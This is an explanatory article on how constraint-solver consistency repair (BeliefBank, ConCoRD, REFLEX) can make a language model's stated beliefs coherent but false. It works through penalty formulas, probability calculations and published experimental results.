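# When consistency repair makes a language model's stated beliefs coherent but false

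## Stated beliefs, consistency and truth

A language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, often gives contradictory answers when a user asks it many questions on one subject. Consistency repair changes some of those answers so that fewer of them contradict one another. Several research systems do this automatically by collecting a model's yes-or-no answers, linking them by logical rules, and changing the ones that fit worst with the rest. The repaired answers are more consistent but can still be false, and a repair sometimes overturns a correct answer because it contradicts mistaken ones. The subject is related to an old philosophical dispute over coherentism, the view that beliefs are justified by supporting one another.

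Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) recorded a contradiction of this kind in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model correctly answered no in 198 of 200 tries. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it again answered no in 126 of 200 tries. In the example they print, its reasoning for the first answer compares hemispheres, while its reasoning for the second treats "south of" as meaningless for places on different continents. Across 4,834 such pairs of questions, the share showing a similar systematic bias toward one answer ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini.

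Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones still give inconsistent answers when the wording gets harder. In *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.4 stayed consistent on 86% of the propositional-logic problems but on only half of those with stacked negations, such as "it is not the case that X is not Y". In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), models changed their answer only 28.9% to 62.6% of the time when the question was negated.

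People who rely on such answers get different information depending on how they phrase the question. A more theoretical reason to target contradictions is that finding them doesn't require an answer key. A reader who knows no geography can see that one of the two "no" answers must be wrong. In *A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this approach to check a model on unlabelled sentences. The model had to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or neither. If a first sentence entails a second, and the second contradicts a third, then the first must contradict the third. The model scored about 90% on the standard test but broke this rule in about 46% of the triples where it applied.

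### What counts as a stated belief

A stated belief is a statement that a model affirms when asked whether it is true. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) uses this test, counting X as a belief if the model answers "yes" to "Is X true?". *Language Models with Rationality* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2023) uses the same test and notes that a stricter one could also require the model to answer "yes" to paraphrases of X and to its implications. Repair systems usually store a confidence with each answer. *BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) records a sentence, a true-or-false label and a strength between 0 and 1, for example "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9.

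Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether a model's "yes" reflects anything settled. The most favourable result is in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026). Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three fields (kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasting social-science experiments) and gave each model 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability and most for a decision. They then tried to account for all 16 responses with a single number per case, read as a degree of belief. For the most capable models, a number inferred from some of the responses put the remaining ones in the right order roughly 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models fitted much less well, and their choices often shifted when the same decision was framed as a bet. In the two models examined for this, about half of the variation in repeated answers on one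 case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to write first, so what looks like a belief may depend partly on the conversation.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis in one conversation and for a decision on the same patient in another. If the reported probability reflected all the information the model had, the decision would add no information about the patient's true condition. For every model on every dataset, the decision did add information. Knowing it reduced forecast error by a modest amount for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, about 5% or 6% on average, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found a cruder mismatch when they had a small open-weight model steer through a grid of walls. In three failures they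 single out, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and moved that way anyway.

How a model is questioned also affects how consistent its stated beliefs are. According to *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), probabilities gathered in separate conversations frequently break the rules of probability, while those that stronger models give within one dialogue mostly obey them. This is a problem for consistency repair because the systems generally ask their first round of questions one at a time. Consistent answers also don't always reflect one fixed belief. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that must keep a secret object in a game of twenty questions. Its target can change from one object to another even though its yes-or-no answers never contradict each other.

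Even a model's stored confidence in a belief doesn't show how fragile that belief is. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, imagine a model that gives equal support to "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" but also finds "Oslo is in Sweden" plausible. Its belief that Oslo is in Norway is then the more fragile of the two. The paper estimates this fragility in 12 models. In 83.3% of the combinations of model and subject, fragile beliefs moved more, on average, than equally strong but less fragile ones when a user kept challenging them. "Stated belief" is therefore best read as a description of what a model affirms, with no claim about an inner state.

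### Answers that rest on other answers

To repair a set of stated beliefs, a system needs information about how the beliefs relate to one another. One way to get it is to have the model give reasons for them. Premises are statements offered in support of a conclusion, and they entail the conclusion if it cannot be false while they are all true.

Entailer builds such support step by step. Given the candidate answer "A paperclip is made of metal", the model writes two premises, "A paperclip is made of steel" and "Steel is a metal". The system then asks the same model whether each premise is true and whether the premises, true or not, entail the conclusion. Each answer is a score between 0 and 1, and the argument's score is the product of these scores. In this example, the first premise scored 0.995 and the entailment 0.998; if the second premise scored 0.99, the argument would score about 0.983.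 The system samples several sets of premises and keeps the best. It then looks for premises that support those premises, and continues as long as arguing for a statement gives a higher score than asking the model about it directly.

Earlier reasoning programs worked back to facts that someone had supplied from outside. Entailer works back to statements that the model strongly affirms, and bases the answer on those. Tafjord and colleagues call the resulting chains "truthful", meaning that they reflect the model's own stated beliefs, so a chain can be truthful in this sense even if every statement it ultimately rests on is false.

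An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are also true. Only soundness guarantees a true conclusion. An early version of Entailer generated the argument that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs. This argument is valid, but its second premise is false. REFLEX, the 2023 system of Kassner and colleagues, accepted the argument that spiders catch their prey with trickery because some animals do and a spider is an animal. Both premises are true, but the conclusion does not follow from them.

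Because the two faults are independent, training data for such systems has to mark them separately. Tafjord and colleagues had crowdworkers judge 3,673 machine-written arguments that supported wrong answers, rating the truth of each premise separately from the entailment. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) makes a related distinction, labelling each syllogism both for validity and for whether its conclusion is believable. Psychologists have long known that people tend to let a conclusion's believability affect their judgement of an argument's validity.

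### Measuring consistency and accuracy

A constraint is a rule that links the truth values of statements, such as "if X is a bird, X has wings". A set of stated beliefs violates this constraint if it affirms that a swallow is a bird and denies that a swallow has wings. If the set denies that a swallow is a bird, the constraint does not apply. Many constraints also carry a weight, which expresses how strongly the rule should hold.

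The usual score counts only constraints that apply. Li and colleagues introduced it under the name conditional violation, written with the Greek letter tau, and both papers by Kassner and colleagues use it in this form:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{number of violated constraints}}{\text{number of applicable constraints}}, \qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \tau$$

The measured rate of violations depends heavily on the denominator. One rule that Li and colleagues tested is that if one sentence contradicts another, the second also contradicts the first. One of their models broke this rule in 18.6% of all sentence pairs, but in 60.3% of the pairs where it had predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. A model can get a low rate on the first measure simply by rarely predicting contradictions. Tau does not use the weights, so a violated rule of thumb counts as much as a violated definition.

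A model can also get a high consistency score by chance. An "if-then" rule about two statements holds under three of the four ways of labelling them true or false, so coin tosses would satisfy it 75% of the time. Leaving out the cases where the rule does not apply only lowers this to 50%. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (Richardson, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) corrects for chance by measuring how much of the possible improvement over a coin toss a model achieves. On this scale, a model that satisfies a rule with probability 0.80 where chance gives 0.75 scores only 0.2.

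None of these figures involves the facts about swallows or sentences. Accuracy does: it is the share of statements that carry the correct label. When most of the statements are false, accuracy flatters a system that denies everything. If one statement in ten is true, blanket denial scores 90%. For this reason Kassner and colleagues in 2021 reported F1, which combines two other quantities. Precision is the share of affirmed statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that the system affirms. F1 is their harmonic mean:

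$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The unrepaired model had a recall of about 98% and a precision of about 54%, which gives an F1 of about 70%. It affirmed nearly every true statement about the animals and plants, but nearly half of the statements it affirmed were false, including "A poodle is a bathroom."

### Three statements about a swallow

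A small example shows how beliefs can be consistent but false. Take the statements "a swallow is a bird", "a swallow is a fish" and "a swallow has feathers". The first and third are true. The statements are linked by four constraints that hold for living animals: a bird is not a fish, a fish is not a bird, a bird has feathers, and whatever has feathers is a bird. There are eight ways to label the three statements true or false.

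| Bird | Fish | Feathers | Correct labels | Violated / applicable | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | 3 of 3 | 0 / 3 | 1 |
| false | true | false | 0 of 3 | 0 / 1 | 1 |
| false | false | false | 1 of 3 | 0 / 0 | undefined |
| true | true | true | 2 of 3 | 2 / 4 | 0.5 |
| true | false | false | 2 of 3 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| false | true | true | 1 of 3 | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| false | false | true | 2 of 3 | 1 / 1 | 0 |
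| true | true | false | 1 of 3 | 3 / 3 | 0 |

The set that makes the swallow a featherless fish gets all three statements wrong but has a perfect consistency score. The set that affirms all three gets two right, with an F1 of 0.8, but its consistency score is only 0.5. Denying "bird" and "fish" while affirming "feathers" also gets two right, but its consistency score is zero. The constraints rule out five of the eight sets, but they don't show which of the remaining three is the true one.

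Removing a contradiction can make a model's stated beliefs less accurate. Suppose a model affirms "fish" and "feathers" and denies "bird", and only its answer about feathers is correct. The only single change that removes every violation is to deny "feathers", which makes all three answers wrong.

If every statement in a set is labelled correctly and every constraint is true, no constraint can be violated, because truths do not contradict one another. A violation therefore proves that at least one label or constraint is wrong. In practice the constraint may be wrong, since many of the rules in use are generalisations with exceptions. Given the rule "if X is a bird, X can fly", a perfectly accurate set of beliefs about penguins has a consistency score below 1. A set of beliefs can also be consistent but false, as the featherless fish example shows.

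A violation also does not show which answers are wrong. Kassner and colleagues describe a model that affirmed two false statements, "a river delta is a kind of water reservoir" and "a water reservoir could always provide freshwater". Together these entail that river deltas are reservoirs that could always provide freshwater, which the model correctly denied. A constraint solver, the program that decides which answers to change, has to choose among the three using the model's confidences and the weights on the rules.

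## How a constraint solver repairs answers, and how it overturns a correct one

A constraint solver assigns a penalty to every change to a model's answers and to every broken constraint, then looks for the set of true/false labels with the lowest total penalty. This task is called weighted MaxSAT, short for weighted maximum satisfiability. Its input is a list of clauses, each made of one or more statements joined by "or", any of which may be negated. A clause holds if at least one of its parts is true. An answer is a clause with a single part, such as "a poodle is a dog". The rule "if a poodle is a dog, a poodle has a tail" becomes "a poodle is not a dog, or a poodle has a tail", which fails only if a poodle is a dog without a tail.

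Each clause carries a penalty, which a set of labels incurs if the clause fails. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) separates soft clauses of this kind from hard clauses, which every solution has to satisfy. The solver minimises

$$\text{total penalty} = \sum_{\text{changed answers } i} w_i \; + \sum_{\text{broken constraints } j} v_j$$

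where $w_i$ is the penalty for changing answer $i$ and $v_j$ is the penalty for breaking constraint $j$.

BeliefBank, by Kassner and colleagues, sets a penalty of 0.9 for reversing the answer "a poodle is a dog" and 0.8 for breaking the rule that dogs have tails. Suppose the model also denies, with a confidence of 0.6, that a poodle has a tail. The solver can deny that a poodle is a dog (0.9), leave both answers alone and break the rule (0.8), or affirm that a poodle has a tail (0.6). It chooses the last option because that has the smallest penalty. If the model had denied the tail with a confidence of 0.85, breaking the rule would have had the smallest penalty, and the contradiction would have stayed.

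The same arithmetic often gives the right result. BeliefBank's model affirmed both that a pine is a plant and that it is a vertebrate, which an exclusion rule forbids. Denying "plant" would have broken several more rules, because the model also affirmed that a pine is a tree. Denying "vertebrate" gave a lower total penalty and was correct. The solver kept the true answers because they had more connections than the false one. The penalty is calculated without checking any facts about pines, though, so the solver would also have kept a well-connected group of false answers.

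More recent systems refine the search but still have this problem. The system in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs a solver after every answer and, when it finds a contradiction, starts the repair from an "unsat core", a group of commitments that cannot all be true. The core locates the conflict but doesn't identify which of its members is false.

### Where the penalties come from

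In BeliefBank, the penalty for changing an answer is the model's confidence in that answer multiplied by a factor λ, which sets how much answers count relative to rules. The rules come mostly from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, and the researchers removed false ones by hand. "Forward" rules, such as "if X is a dog, X has a tail", and exclusion rules, such as "if X is a dog, X is not a bird", share one weight. "Backward" rules, such as "if X has a tail, X is a dog or a cat or ...", have a lower weight. To set the weights, Kassner and colleagues tried many combinations on 1,072 labelled facts about seven animals and plants, and kept the one with the highest F1 after repair. The weights therefore depend partly on outside information about which statements are true.

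Such a system works only on subjects for which somebody has written rules by hand. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) introduced ConCoRD, which replaces the rules with the judgements of a second model, trained to decide whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. In one of the paper's illustrations, a model's top answer to both "What is the capital of Afghanistan?" and "What is the capital of Georgia?" is Tbilisi. The second model detects a contradiction, and the solver changes the first answer to Kabul.

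ConCoRD scores a set of labels by multiplying numbers together. An answer that the model considers true with probability $p$ contributes its odds, $p/(1-p)$, if the solver accepts it, and 1 if it doesn't. A relation that the second model detects with probability $q$ contributes 1 if the labels respect it and $1-q$ if they don't. The solver looks for the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for yes-or-no answers the system in effect minimises

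$$\beta \sum_{\text{changed answers}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} \; + \; (1-\beta) \sum_{\text{broken relations}} \ln\frac{1}{1-q_j}$$

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the first model's answers get relative to the relations. At β = 1 the relations have no influence, and at β = 0 the answers have none. Mitchell and colleagues tuned β separately for each task. On BeliefBank's questions, the best values were 0.75 and 0.80 for two sizes of model, so a broken relation counted for only a quarter to a third of its nominal weight relative to an answer. On open-ended questions accompanied by a relevant passage, the best values were between 0.07 and 0.11, so a broken relation counted for 8 to 13 times its nominal weight. A designer evidently cannot set β once and reuse it across tasks.

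In REFLEX, the 2023 system, the same model supplies both the statements and the rules. It builds chains of premises as Entailer does, and gives a confidence for every statement and every rule. These confidences cluster near 0 and 1, so Kassner and colleagues rescale them. A confidence $c$ becomes the penalty

$$e^{k(c-1)}$$

with $k$ = 9 for statements. For the rules that the model generates, $k$ is 36 and the result is multiplied by 1.02. A statement at 0.9 therefore has a penalty of 0.41, while a rule at 0.9 has a penalty of only 0.03 and is almost free to break. Each statement also has a negated twin in the graph, with a strong soft rule that exactly one of the two is true.

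The three formulas price the same confidence very differently:

| Confidence in the answer | BeliefBank, before λ | ConCoRD, before β | REFLEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.91 |

The columns use different units, so only the ratios within a column matter. Suppose one answer at 0.99 conflicts with several answers at 0.8. Overturning the stronger answer takes two of the weaker ones under BeliefBank's penalties, four under ConCoRD's and six under REFLEX's.

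### When the cheapest repair is the most probable one

Only one of these price lists has a direct justification in probability theory. Suppose that each answer $i$ is correct with probability $p_i$, and that errors are independent, meaning that one mistake makes another neither more nor less likely. The probability that a particular group of answers is wrong and all the others are right is then

$$P = \prod_{\text{kept}} p_i \prod_{\text{changed}} (1-p_i) = \Big(\prod_{\text{all}} p_i\Big) \prod_{\text{changed}} \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

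The first factor on the right is the same for every repair. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$-\ln P = \text{constant} + \sum_{\text{changed}} \ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The log-odds of an answer with probability $p$ is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If the penalty for changing each answer is its log-odds, then among the repairs that satisfy the hard rules, the one with the lowest total penalty gives the most probable set of labels. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024) state this equivalence in *A Complexity Map of Probabilistic Reasoning for Neurosymbolic Classification Techniques* for neural networks whose outputs must obey logical rules.

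ConCoRD's penalty for breaking a soft rule also has a probabilistic reading. Suppose a detected relation is real with probability $q$. If it is real, labels that break it are impossible, and if it is not, their probability is unchanged. On average, their probability is multiplied by $1-q$, which is ConCoRD's factor. This reading requires β = ½. Any other value in effect scales all the model's log-odds by one common factor, which is an improvement only if the model's confidences are all off in the same way.

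With other penalties, the repair with the lowest total penalty can be improbable. Suppose a statement S has probability 0.99 and excludes two others, each with probability 0.8. Under BeliefBank's penalties, denying S adds 0.99 and denying the other two adds 1.6, so the solver denies S. The probability that S is false and the other two are true is 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064, but the probability that S is true and the other two are false is 0.99 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0396. The solver's choice is therefore about one-sixth as probable as the alternative. Tuning a rule weight or λ on labelled facts can reduce the number of such mistakes, but no value of λ changes the size of one answer's penalty relative to another's.

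Log-odds penalties are reliable only if the confidences behind them are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the answers given at 0.9 are correct. Language models are close to calibrated after their first stage of training, on large amounts of text. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), post-training, the later stage that turns them into assistants, makes their probabilities much less reliable. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares models' answers to 22,267 factual questions before and after post-training. The models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors before post-training, and 10 to 35 times as many afterwards. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 2 percentage points to about 26.

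This does particular damage in a solver. If the answers a model gives at 0.99 are correct only 80% of the time, the penalty for changing one should be 1.39, but the log-odds formula sets it at 4.60. The confident errors become the hardest to remove, and each can outweigh three correct answers at 0.8. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of commercial models, Moore found that the models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tests, but substantially underconfident on easy ones. A single factor such as λ or β moves all the answer penalties in the same direction, so it cannot correct both.

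The assumption of independent errors is even harder to satisfy. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) analyses an older voting problem that the log-odds formula also solves. Several experts answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a known chance of being right. If the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the experts err independently, the best rule is to add up the log-odds of the experts on each side and choose the side with the larger total. Berend and Kontorovich describe independence as the only truly restrictive assumption of the two, because anyone with enough data can estimate a bias towards one answer and correct for it. They also show that if the experts' chances of being right are unknown and must be estimated from past answers, no single rule is best in every case.

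A consistency repair adds up answers in much the same way, but they all come from one model instead of separate experts. REFLEX is an extreme case because it queries the model separately about a statement and its negation. It then applies a penalty for contradicting each answer, although a misconception about river deltas would probably distort both. The same model also generates the rules.

### How a correct answer about river deltas is overturned

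In the river-delta example, REFLEX's solver changed the model's one correct answer, its denial of the conclusion. This removed the contradiction but left all three answers wrong.

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how a solver can overturn a correct answer. Let A be "a river delta is a kind of water reservoir", B "a water reservoir could always provide freshwater" and C "river deltas are a type of water reservoir that could always provide freshwater". Suppose the model affirms A and B with a confidence of 0.8 each and denies C with a confidence of 0.7, giving C a probability of 0.3. Suppose also that the confidences are calibrated, that errors are independent, and that "A and B imply C" is a hard rule. These assumptions favor the solver, since real confidences rarely meet them.

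The model's original answers violate the rule. Changing either A or B carries a penalty of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and changing C carries a penalty of ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the solver affirms C. The formulas of BeliefBank and REFLEX lead to the same choice. When changing any one of several answers would settle a conflict, the solver changes the least confident answer under every formula in which the penalty rises with confidence. The formula matters only when the solver has to compare different kinds of changes or different numbers of them.

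There are eight ways to label the three statements. The original one (A and B true, C false) had a weight of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 before the rule excluded it. The seven permitted ones have a total weight of 0.552. Dividing each weight by that total gives its probability once the rule is taken into account:

| A | B | C | Weight | Probability given the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.192 | 0.35 |
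| true | false | false | 0.112 | 0.20 |
| false | true | false | 0.112 | 0.20 |
| true | false | true | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| false | true | true | 0.048 | 0.09 |
| false | false | false | 0.028 | 0.05 |
| false | false | true | 0.012 | 0.02 |

The solver returns the first row, which is the most probable but has only a 0.35 chance of being wholly correct. The four rows in which C is true add up to 0.54, so the solver's one change is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The contradiction also lowers the probabilities of A and B from 0.8 to 0.64, because one way to explain the conflict is that a premise is false. The repaired set still records both as true. The row that matches the actual facts, with all three statements false, has a probability of 0.05.

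Given the rule, the repair reduces the average number of errors in the three labels very slightly, from 1.27 to 1.18.

If the model denies C with a confidence of 0.75 instead of 0.7, the solver changes C to true even though C is more likely to be false. It still changes C rather than A or B because the model is less confident about C (0.75) than about A or B (0.8). But the rows in which C is true now have a total weight of 0.25, against 0.27 for the rows in which it is false, so the probability of C is 0.48. The solver makes this mistake because it compares single rows instead of totals. The weight against C is split among three rows (A is wrong, B is wrong, or both are), and each has less weight than the row in which all three statements are true. In this example, the same thing happens whenever the model's confidence in denying C is between about 0.735 and 0.8.

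*Relaxed Survey Propagation for The Weighted Maximum Satisfiability Problem* (2014) distinguishes finding the single most probable set of labels from finding each statement's marginal probability, which is the total probability of all the sets in which that statement is true. Marginal probabilities are generally harder to compute, although approximations can be quick. *FactCorrector* (2026), a system for correcting long texts, approximates the marginal probabilities of the claims in a text in under 0.05 seconds per case.

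Marginal probabilities would have kept the doubt about C visible, but they would not have corrected the false premises, and the pattern of answers doesn't show that those premises are false. Another of Kassner and colleagues' examples for REFLEX has the same structure. The model affirmed that heating ice will cause it to melt and that melting will result in a puddle, but denied that heating ice will leave a puddle. The solver changed the denial to an affirmation, this time correctly. Given the same confidences and rules, a solver has to treat the ice and river delta examples alike. A verified fact about reservoirs would distinguish them, but it would have to come from outside the set.

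After a repair, REFLEX discards any rules that the new labels still break. The remaining graph is therefore always consistent, and the system presents it as the explanation of its answer. In the river-delta case, a reader would see two premises, a valid inference and a conclusion, with no sign that the model had originally labeled the conclusion false.

### How weak rules turn a rat into a cat

BeliefBank's best-known mistake depends on many rules, unlike the river-delta mistake, which takes only one. The model correctly denied that a rat is a cat, and the solver overturned that answer. *Enriching a Model's Notion of Belief using a Persistent Memory* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021), an early draft of the BeliefBank paper, gives a fuller account. The model had affirmed that rats have tails, have fur and catch mice, and several rules treated each of these traits as a weak sign of being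 a cat. The model had also correctly denied that a rat is a feline, and a strong rule said that a cat is a feline. That rule should have stopped the solver from classifying a rat as a cat, but its weight was finite, so the solver could break it by accepting a penalty.

The weak signs come from the reversed rules. "If X is a cat, X has a tail" is a sensible forward rule, but reversing it to "if X has a tail, X is a cat" is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Kassner and colleagues included reversed rules to discourage the solver from labelling everything false, and gave them low weights because they are unreliable. The final version of BeliefBank makes the reversed rule more reasonable by listing all the animals with tails as alternatives, but the solver made the mistake there too.

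Suppose, for illustration, that seven backward rules, each with a weight of 0.3, favour "a rat is a cat". The model's denial, with a weight of 0.9, and the rule that excludes non-felines from the class of cats, with a weight of 1.0, count against it. Keeping the correct answer breaks all seven backward rules, which have a total weight of 7 × 0.3 = 2.1. Changing it violates constraints with a total weight of 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.9, so the solver changes the answer. With six backward rules, the first total would have been 1.8 and the solver would have kept the correct answer. The result therefore depends on how many traits of cats the compilers of the rule list happened to include.

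Making the strong rule stronger may not help. Suppose that changing "a rat is not a feline" would add a total penalty of 1.1, including penalties for the other rules it would break. With the strong rule at 1.0, breaking that rule adds a smaller penalty. If a designer makes the rule unbreakable, the solver can still affirm both "a rat is a cat" and "a rat is a feline" for a total penalty of 0.9 + 1.1 = 2.0, which is less than 2.1. The repaired set then satisfies the strong rule but contains two false statements about rats instead of one. The early draft describes the discovery and tuning of constraints as an open problem.

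Adding up weak evidence is reasonable if the pieces are independent. In log-odds terms, a penalty of 0.3 multiplies the odds of "cat" by $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. Seven independent signs multiply the odds by $e^{2.1}$, about 8.2, while the opposing evidence divides them by $e^{1.9}$, about 6.7, so the signs narrowly outweigh it.

But the traits of a rat are not independent signs of being a cat. Tails and fur are common among small mammals, so once we know that a rat is a small mammal, its tail and fur are almost no further evidence that it is a cat. In the extreme case where all seven signs come from one source, so that they are either all misleading or all informative, they should together count as one sign. The odds would then rise by a factor of 1.35 instead of 8.2, the penalty for keeping the correct answer would be 0.3 instead of 2.1, and the solver would not flip the answer. The solver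 still applies a penalty of 2.1, counting the same evidence seven times, because the MaxSAT total has no term for overlap between constraints.

Calibration doesn't solve this, because each of the seven rules could have the right weight on its own and the sum would still be too large. ConCoRD reduces double counting only by deleting duplicate constraints before solving, keeping the one with the highest weight. Constraints about tails and constraints about fur are not duplicates, so it would keep both.

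### Beliefs with many consequences

Mitchell and colleagues noticed that a true belief with many consequences is easy to overturn, even if most of those consequences check out. If a model affirms that a sparrow is a bird and the second model detects that this entails twelve other statements, a mistaken answer about any of the twelve creates a conflict. The solver can remove all such conflicts by denying that a sparrow is a bird, because an entailment can't be violated when its premise is denied.

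Suppose the model marks "a sparrow is a bird" true, correctly marks ten of the twelve consequences true, and wrongly marks the other two false, with a confidence of 0.95 in each answer. Every entailment has a probability of 0.9. With answers and relations weighted equally, each broken entailment adds a penalty of ln(1/0.1) = 2.30. Keeping the belief and breaking two entailments gives a total penalty of 4.61, while correcting the two wrong answers gives 5.89. Marking "a sparrow is a bird" false gives only 2.94, so the solver makes that change. The ten correct consequences don't affect the result, because an entailment with a true conclusion holds whether or not the belief is true.

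To counter this, Mitchell and colleagues added what they call entailment correction. An entailment now gets full credit only if both the belief and the consequence are true. Other ways of satisfying it, such as denying the belief, incur half the penalty of a broken entailment. In the sparrow example, the penalty for keeping the belief is still 4.61, while the penalty for denying it is 2.94 plus twelve half-penalties of 1.15, or about 16.8, so the solver keeps the belief. In effect, each true consequence now supports the belief as strongly as each false one counts against it.

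The correction improved the results in five of the six combinations of models that Mitchell and colleagues list. It works by letting the truth of a consequence support the belief that entails it, which is the same backward inference that led BeliefBank to accept "a rat is a cat". Having a tail and having fur would count in favour of that belief under this correction too. The correction helps prevent a few mistaken answers from overturning a true general belief, but it also makes a false belief with many true consequences harder to remove. Which of the two errors is more common depends on the subject and the model, and a designer can find out only by checking repaired answers against the truth.

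### When an early mistake spoils later answers

To help prevent contradictions, BeliefBank can also add three of its stored answers to a new question. The model answered yes when asked whether swallows have gills, but correctly answered no when the question was repeated with the reminder that swallows are not fish. One version of the system chooses the reminders by using the constraints to find the stored answers that would conflict most with a "yes" or a "no" to the new question.

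Those answers also do the most harm if they are wrong. In one case, the model had wrongly answered that a poodle is not a mammal. When the system fed this back as context, the model changed its answer to "is a poodle a dog?" from yes to no. Kassner and colleagues note that the outcome therefore depends on the order of the questions, especially if the first few answers are wrong.

This second error is worse for the solver than an ordinary one because it removes the contradiction that could have exposed the first. Without the reminder, the stored answers would have been "a poodle is a dog" and "a poodle is not a mammal". These break the rule that dogs are mammals, which could have led the solver to revise one of them. With the reminder, the stored answers are "a poodle is not a dog" and "a poodle is not a mammal", which break no rule. The solver also treats the second answer as separate evidence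 for the first, even though the first answer produced it.

The model in BeliefBank was small and dates from 2021, but later models are also sensitive to mistakes in their context. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models working on long tasks became more likely to err after seeing their own earlier errors, and their accuracy on later steps fell as the experimenters inserted more errors into the record. Among models that answer without first reasoning at length, larger ones were no less prone to this.

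Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, tested 11 models that do reason at length. They showed each model an incorrect solution to a problem and told it to check that solution before writing a new one. Most of the tasks were in mathematics, science and programming, chosen so that strong models solved them only some of the time. On ten problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model, fell from 52% to 18%. The strongest models were affected much less. Across four such sets of competition problems, one incorrect solution lowered the accuracy of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro by at most about six percentage points, and sometimes not at all. On most tasks, explicitly warning the open-weight models that the solution was incorrect did not remove the effect. Correct solutions in the context generally helped, which fits the BeliefBank finding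 that feedback is useful when the stored answers are mostly right.

A model's initial confidence only partly protects a correct answer. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports how often models solved each of a set of spatial puzzles in 50 attempts, with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. If confidence protected answers, a model would reliably solve the same puzzles in both conditions. After two of its own wrong answers, GPT-4.1's success rates were almost unrelated to its rates without them, with a rank correlation of 0.13, where 1 means the puzzles rank in the same order. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52. A penalty based on the confidence a model expresses when asked a question in isolation may therefore poorly predict how it will answer when it also sees other stored beliefs.

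Asking each question separately avoids this kind of contamination. Cheng and colleagues compared two ways of using repeated attempts by GPT-OSS-20B. Accuracy gradually declined when each attempt started from the previous one, but rose steadily when the attempts were separate and the most common answer was chosen. Separate attempts still share the model's misconceptions, so a vote among them can correct occasional slips but not an error that the model makes nearly every time.

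## What experiments show about consistency and accuracy

Repair systems almost always make a model's stated beliefs more consistent, but their effect on accuracy varies much more. Accuracy rose sharply in the first experiments, barely changed in a later one, and occasionally fell. Most of the large accuracy gains came in experiments where the designers also supplied correct information from outside the model, through the rules, the weights or the training labels.

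### BeliefBank's gains

In 2021 Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. The model was Macaw, a small question-answering model. They asked the questions in ten batches and, after each batch, scored all the answers collected so far. These were the scores at the end, in percent:

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw answers | 69.3 | 72.5 |
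| Solver alone | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Random reminders about the same animal or plant | 77.8 | 72.3 |
| Reminders chosen for relevance | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Relevant reminders and solver | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver greatly improved both consistency and F1, but the two didn't always rise together. Random reminders raised F1 by 8.5 points but didn't change consistency. With the solver alone, consistency was highest after the first batch, at 98.2%, when F1 was only 72.3%. Consistency then fell to 96.0% while F1 rose by 13.5 points. The first batch probably contained few linked answers, so the solver could remove nearly every conflict but had little evidence about which answers were wrong.

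Kassner and colleagues also asked every question again with reminders drawn from the raw answers to all the others. This gave each question the largest possible pool of reminders, but F1 reached only 74.5%. They attribute this to mistakes in the pool, which the step-by-step versions had partly corrected.

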